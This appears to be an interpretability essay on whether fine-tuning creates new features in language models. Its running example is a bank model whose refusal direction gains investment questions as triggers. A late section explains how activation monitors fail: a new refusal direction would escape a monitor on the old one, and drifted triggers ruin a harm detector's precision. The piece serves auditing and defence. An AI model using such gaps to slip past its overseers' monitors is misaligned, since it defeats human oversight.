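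Keeping a concept out of pre-training is surprisingly hard. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some French from fragments in English documents. They removed medical text token by token from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest scored around chance on two medical exams but predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. In one version, the model could read medical words as context but was not trained to predict them, and Rathi and Radford point out that it might still have formed representations of them. For named entities, *LMEnt* (2025) provides 12 language models and labels every entity mention in their training data, so researchers can check that an entity was absent before teaching it to a model.

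### What favours building over reuse

A new feature requires that the base model lacked it, but withholding a concept doesn't mean that fine-tuning will build one, as the two-map models show. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, give a possible reason. They analysed simple linear networks and found that, with some initial weights, fine-tuning acts as if it were minimising

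$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_{\text{FT},i}^2}{|\beta_{\text{PT},i}|}$$

where $\beta_{\text{PT},i}$ and $\beta_{\text{FT},i}$ are the strengths of feature $i$ after pre-training and fine-tuning. Using a feature that had a strength of 0.01 after pre-training costs 100 times as much as using one that had a strength of 1. The network will then prefer old features whenever they fit the data. Other initial weights remove this preference, but Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice gives both the strongest preference for old features and the strongest preference for using only a few.

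They also trained image classifiers on 98 classes and then fine-tuned them on two they had left out. With the initial weights that the theory favours, the last layer used fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, and the dimensions it used stayed aligned with the old ones. A network can therefore learn even withheld classes mostly by reusing existing features.

The amount of data probably matters too. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that linear representations of a relation consistently formed once its subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's pre-training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. Mehri and Schütze trained on each new fact only about 80 times, in four wordings over 20 passes. Small fine-tuning sets may therefore be unable to build linear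 features, but this is conjecture. The thresholds come from pre-training, which uses different learning rates and more varied text, and relations sometimes became linear with less data.

Jain and colleagues have direct evidence that a higher learning rate can replace a shortcut with a new ability. According to the theorem, the ratio between layers matters as well as the overall rate. We can't tell from either result what rate would make a large language model build a feature.

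The evidence on adapter rank is weaker. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that low-rank adapters favour an existing persona, which is one reason to expect higher-rank adapters to build more new features. *Discovery by Dreaming* (2026) claims that adapters below rank 128 are too small to integrate knowledge from different domains. It found an accuracy gain of 5.6 percentage points at rank 256 in Llama-3.1-8B, but none at the same rank in Qwen-2.5-72B, with only two usable runs. In image models, *AdapterTune* (2026) found that small adapters beat full fine-tuning in 10 of 15 comparisons, while full fine-tuning led by 1.2–4.6 points in four comparisons on two datasets that differed more from the original training data. Full fine-tuning may have led there because those datasets required more new features, but both studies measured only accuracy. A low rank also doesn't rule out new features, because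 rank limits only how many directions an adapter can add. Boursier and Flammarion note that LoRA could solve their task, which needs only one new feature.

Longer training gives a new feature time to form. In the theorem, the delay before it forms grows with the number of old features. In one experiment, Boursier and Flammarion first trained only the output layer and then the whole network at a single rate. The network did best on new data at epoch 160, before it had properly learned the new feature. By epoch 5,000 it had partly learned the feature but did worse because the old features had become distorted. Someone who stopped training at the best test score would therefore have found no new feature, even though further training produced one in a less accurate model.

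## Whether a new detector for an old concept is a new feature

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a chat model to turn down requests for investment advice. Before training, the model's refusal direction was active at layer 15 on harmful requests, such as those for weapons instructions. Afterwards it is also active on questions such as "Which shares should I buy?", and the later layers turn it into a refusal as before. By the definitions used so far, an old feature has gained a new trigger. But someone could reasonably object that a feature for "harmful, or about investments" isn't the feature the model started with. To answer that, we need to decide what makes two features the same.

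### One case under four rules

Suppose we test the bank's model on 1,000 prompts, of which 100 ask for something harmful, 100 ask for investment advice and 800 do neither. Before fine-tuning, the feature is active on the 100 harmful prompts. Afterwards, it is also active on the 100 investment prompts.

One rule identifies a feature by its direction. The directions before and after fine-tuning have a cosine similarity of 1, so they are the same feature under this rule. Galichin and colleagues use much the same rule when they treat a base SAE's latent as the same feature after its triggers have changed.

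We could instead identify the feature by the inputs that activate it. The two sets share 100 prompts out of 200, a Jaccard index of 0.5, so any fairly strict cut-off would make this a different feature. A crosscoder comes close to applying this rule, so it can end up with two latents for one concept.

A third option is to look at what the feature causes. If we add the direction to both models at the same strength and both refuse, the feature is the same.

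The last rule looks at the information the feature carries. The amount of information a feature $F$ gives about a property $Z$ is

$$I(Z;F) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid F)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Before we look at the feature, our uncertainty about whether a prompt is harmful is 0.47 bits. The old feature removed all of it. After fine-tuning, an active feature is equally likely to mean harm or investment advice, so it removes only 0.27 bits, or 57%. By this measure the feature has changed. But if $Z$ is "the developer wants the model to refuse this", the feature removes all the uncertainty both times, because the developer's policy changed too. The information rule therefore can't give a verdict until someone chooses the property.

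The last column of this table covers a limiting case where investment advice has replaced all the old triggers, although the developer still wants the model to refuse harmful requests.

| Rule | Measurement | New trigger added | Old triggers all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Cosine similarity | 1, same | 1, same |
| Inputs | Jaccard index | 0.5, different | 0, different |
| Effects | Refusals when steered | Unchanged, same | Unchanged, same |
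| Information about harm | Share of uncertainty removed | 57%, different | 3%, different |
| Information about the developer's policy | Share of uncertainty removed | 100%, same | 37%, different |

Cut-offs can also miss small changes that add up. Suppose a feature has 100 triggers and each round of fine-tuning replaces five of the original ones. Consecutive versions have a Jaccard index of 95/105, just above 0.9, but after 20 rounds none of the original triggers are left. Directions can drift the same way. If each of four rounds turns a direction by 25 degrees in the same plane, consecutive versions have a cosine similarity of 0.91, but the total turn is 100 degrees. A developer who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one could therefore report "same feature" every time and miss a complete change. To catch this, the developer also needs to compare each version with the original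 base model.

### Why it might not be a new feature

A new law can make it illegal to sell fireworks without changing what "illegal" means. Similarly, the bank's model now refuses investment questions the way it already refused weapons questions, and its later layers needed no training to handle the new case. On this view, the model learned a new application of an old concept.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of content supports this view. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) distinguishes accounts that emphasise the producer of a representation from those, like Millikan's, that emphasise its consumer. In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver slaps its tail on the water and other beavers dive. The slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving helps the other beavers only when there is danger. In a language model, the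 detector is the producer and the readout is the consumer. If the readout determines the content, a new detector doesn't change that content.

Almost any weight update will make some feature start or stop firing on a few prompts. If every such change created a new feature, hardly any feature would last through a single training step, and we would learn very little from counting new features.

However, on Millikan's theory, an unchanged readout isn't quite enough to show that a feature still represents the same thing. What the feature represents depends on when the readout's response serves its function, and that function comes from a history of selection or learning. Producing a refusal helped in pre-training when the document continued with one, but in the bank's fine-tuning it helps when the bank wants the model to refuse. The function may therefore have changed even if every weight in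 the readout stayed the same. Harding raises the related difficulty that pre-training and tuning have different objectives, so it isn't obvious which process gives a component its function.

This view also has trouble with the limiting case, where the direction now fires only on investment advice. We can still call it the refusal feature, because "refusal" describes what it does, but if we had labelled it "harmful request", keeping the label would be misleading. The argument therefore works better for features named after their effects than for features named after their inputs. For example, if the latent for unknown names began to fire only on long names, it would be odd to keep calling it an unknown-name feature, even if it still made the model decline to answer.

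### Why it might be a new feature

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) gives more weight to what activates a state. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because the two vary together lawfully. Such information is everywhere, and *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains that Dretske distinguished it from representation, in which a state plays a content-bearing role in a system's processing. On his account, a state gets its content from the information it carries during a learning period, so it is in error if something else activates it later.

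On Dretske's account, what the feature in the bank's model means depends on when the learning period ended. If it ended with the original training, the feature still means "harmful", and every activation on an investment question is a false alarm. If the learning period includes fine-tuning, the feature has acquired new content. Nothing in the weights determines which is correct, because both kinds of training adjust them in the same way. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* also identifies the learning period as the problematic step in Dretske's account.

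I find the argument from errors more persuasive than the argument from learning periods.

Under Harding's criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. An activation misrepresents an input when it causes later layers to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks, which usually makes the model do worse at its task.

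Before fine-tuning, it would have been a mistake for the refusal feature to activate on "Which shares should I buy?", because the model was supposed to answer that question. After fine-tuning, the same activation with the same readout is correct. If two features are correct in different circumstances, there is a good case that they mean different things.

One reply is that the feature always meant "refuse this" and only the list of things to refuse has changed, just as "illegal" keeps its meaning when the law changes. The disagreement is partly testable, because the direction might carry a reason for refusing as well as an instruction to refuse. In the yoga example from Arditi and colleagues, the steered model refused on the grounds that yoga was dangerous. If the bank's model tells customers that buying shares is dangerous, its later layers are probably responding to the direction as a sign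 of harm. If it says that it isn't allowed to give financial advice, that reason must come from another direction, since a single direction can differ only in strength between harmful requests and requests for financial advice.

An ablation could show that the bank's model uses the refusal direction, but not whether the direction means "harmful" or "refuse this". To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding proposes an intervention that makes every plausible probe for that property less certain and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. But in the bank's model, removing what the refusal direction carries about harm also removes what it carries about investment advice.

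The choice of task matters too. In Harding's framework, the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs carries the information, because a single activation is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. Refusing harmful requests and refusing investment advice could count as two tasks, in which case one direction would support two separate claims about what the model represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the criteria makes such claims less general, and so less useful as explanations. The simplest remedy when comparing two models is to use the same set of prompts for both, including both kinds of request.

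*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example of why both sides can seem right. It applies the same three criteria to a network with a variable that tracks whether two inputs match. If the inputs stand for faces, the variable can represent that they have the same expression. This depends on the variable's place in the computation and on what we assume the inputs stand for. If we fed the same circuit pairs of voices, the variable would still represent sameness, but no longer sameness of facial expression.

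A different argument for "yes" is that the new detector may itself contain a new direction at an earlier layer, but that would be a separate feature from refusal. It also needn't happen. Suppose the base model already has a direction $\hat a$ for investment questions, and fine-tuning changes one matrix to

$$W' = W + \eta\, \hat r\, \hat a^\top$$

where $\hat r$ is the old refusal direction and $\eta$ sets the strength. The model now refuses investment questions, although both directions are old. Anyone who still wants to call this a new feature has to rely entirely on the argument about meaning.

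### How neuroscientists decided what was new

Neuroscientists have faced a similar question about learning in animals. In *Learning by neural reassociation* (2018), Golub, Sadtler and colleagues trained three monkeys to move a cursor with the activity of neurons in their motor cortex. A computer summarised the activity as ten numbers and converted them into cursor movements, so the researchers knew the readout exactly. They then changed the conversion partway through each of 48 sessions. The monkeys' performance dropped abruptly and recovered over several hundred trials, though not completely. To see whether the monkeys had learned new patterns of activity, the researchers measured how far each pattern after learning was from its nearest neighbours before learning. Over one to two hours, the monkeys mostly kept the same patterns but used them for different intended movements. Golub and colleagues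 counted this as reuse, which corresponds to a new trigger for an old feature.

Longer training gave a different result. Emily Oby and colleagues (2019) recorded about 90 neural units and used a similar interface to encourage animals to produce new patterns, which appeared over several days. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* reports that the team also established a causal link between the new patterns and the new behaviour. Both studies identify a pattern by the activity itself, not by what prompts it, so they support the direction rule as a workable way to count. But in both, a pattern that looks new in the experiment might already occur when the animal does something else, just as a search of a base model on too few prompts can miss an existing feature.

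### What each rule means for an audit

The choice of rule can change the main result of a comparison. Suppose a fine-tuned model has 1,000 features. Compared with the base model, 900 are unchanged, 70 have only new triggers, 20 have only new effects, and 10 have new directions, triggers and effects.

| Rule | New features reported | Changes left out | What to search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 10 | New triggers and new effects | Directions that carried no usable information in the base model |
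| Inputs | 80 | New effects | Prompts that newly activate known features |
| Effects | 30 | New triggers | Directions that steer the two models differently |
| Information | 10 to 80, if the properties concern inputs | New effects | Properties that a feature predicts only after fine-tuning |

Two researchers could therefore report 10 and 80 new features in the same model without either making a measurement error. Researchers who report such a count need to say which rule they used.

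If fine-tuning created a second direction that caused refusals in the same way as the old one, the two would count as one feature under the effects rule. But a monitor on the old direction would miss every refusal that the new one caused.

Even when the direction stays the same, a monitor can become much less useful. Suppose the bank uses the refusal direction to flag harmful requests, which make up 0.1% of its traffic, while requests for investment advice make up 5%. Before fine-tuning, every alarm was a harmful request. After fine-tuning, the monitor still catches every harmful request, but it also flags the requests for investment advice, so only about 2% of its alarms are harmful. It is a poor detector of harm even though it still detects the feature perfectly. If fine-tuning had replaced all the old triggers, the monitor would catch no harmful requests. An auditor therefore has to retest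 the monitor on both the old triggers and ordinary traffic, even after confirming that the direction hasn't moved.

Counting features is even harder when a combination of old features represents a concept. In the refusal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues ranked latents on the chat model's activations. The top latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction. A direction rebuilt from eight latents reached 0.30, and one rebuilt from 32 reached 0.44. Only directions rebuilt from 32 or more latents controlled refusal successfully, so no single old latent in this ranking was the refusal feature.

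One could describe this as dozens of old features with new triggers, or as one new feature built from old parts. "Bachelor" combines "unmarried" and "man", and we'd normally still call it a new concept. Fine-tuning can likewise create a new concept by recombining existing ones. It would help to know whether the later layers respond to the combination as a whole. If each latent produces a little refusal separately and the effects roughly add up, there is little reason to count the combination as a new feature. The case for a new feature is much stronger if only the combination produces refusal and it did nothing specific in the base model.

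### Reporting the three parts separately

The bank's model is best described as having the old refusal feature at layer 15 with a new detector, and we can't assume that the feature still means "harmful request". A single label such as "new" or "repurposed" leaves out most of this, so it is better to report the detector, the direction and the readout separately, for a stated layer, token position and set of prompts.

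The entry for the detector should give the feature's activation on old triggers, suspected new triggers and neutral inputs in both models. The entry for the direction should give its similarity to the nearest direction in the base model, and the similarity expected from re-estimating the same direction on different prompts. The entry for the readout should give the effects of adding the direction to each model and of removing it. Any untested part should be marked as untested, not assumed to be unchanged.

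This is how the form might look for the bank's model and two real cases from earlier sections:

| Part | Bank's model (invented) | Refusal in Gemma 2 2B | Backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Changed: now also active on investment questions | Probably changed, but the two models received different prompt formats | A similar direction was already active in the base model on the same text; change in strength not measured |
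| Direction | Unchanged: cosine similarity of 1 | Unsettled: 64 old latents account for 26% of its squared length | Similar: cosine similarity of about 0.74 |
| Readout | Unchanged: steering causes refusal in both models | Not tested in the base model | Probably changed: steering causes backtracking only in the reasoning model |

The feature's name should also describe a part that someone has tested. "The direction that causes refusal when added at layer 15" is a claim about the readout, while "the direction active on harmful requests" is a claim about the detector. Fine-tuning can make one of these claims false while the other stays true.
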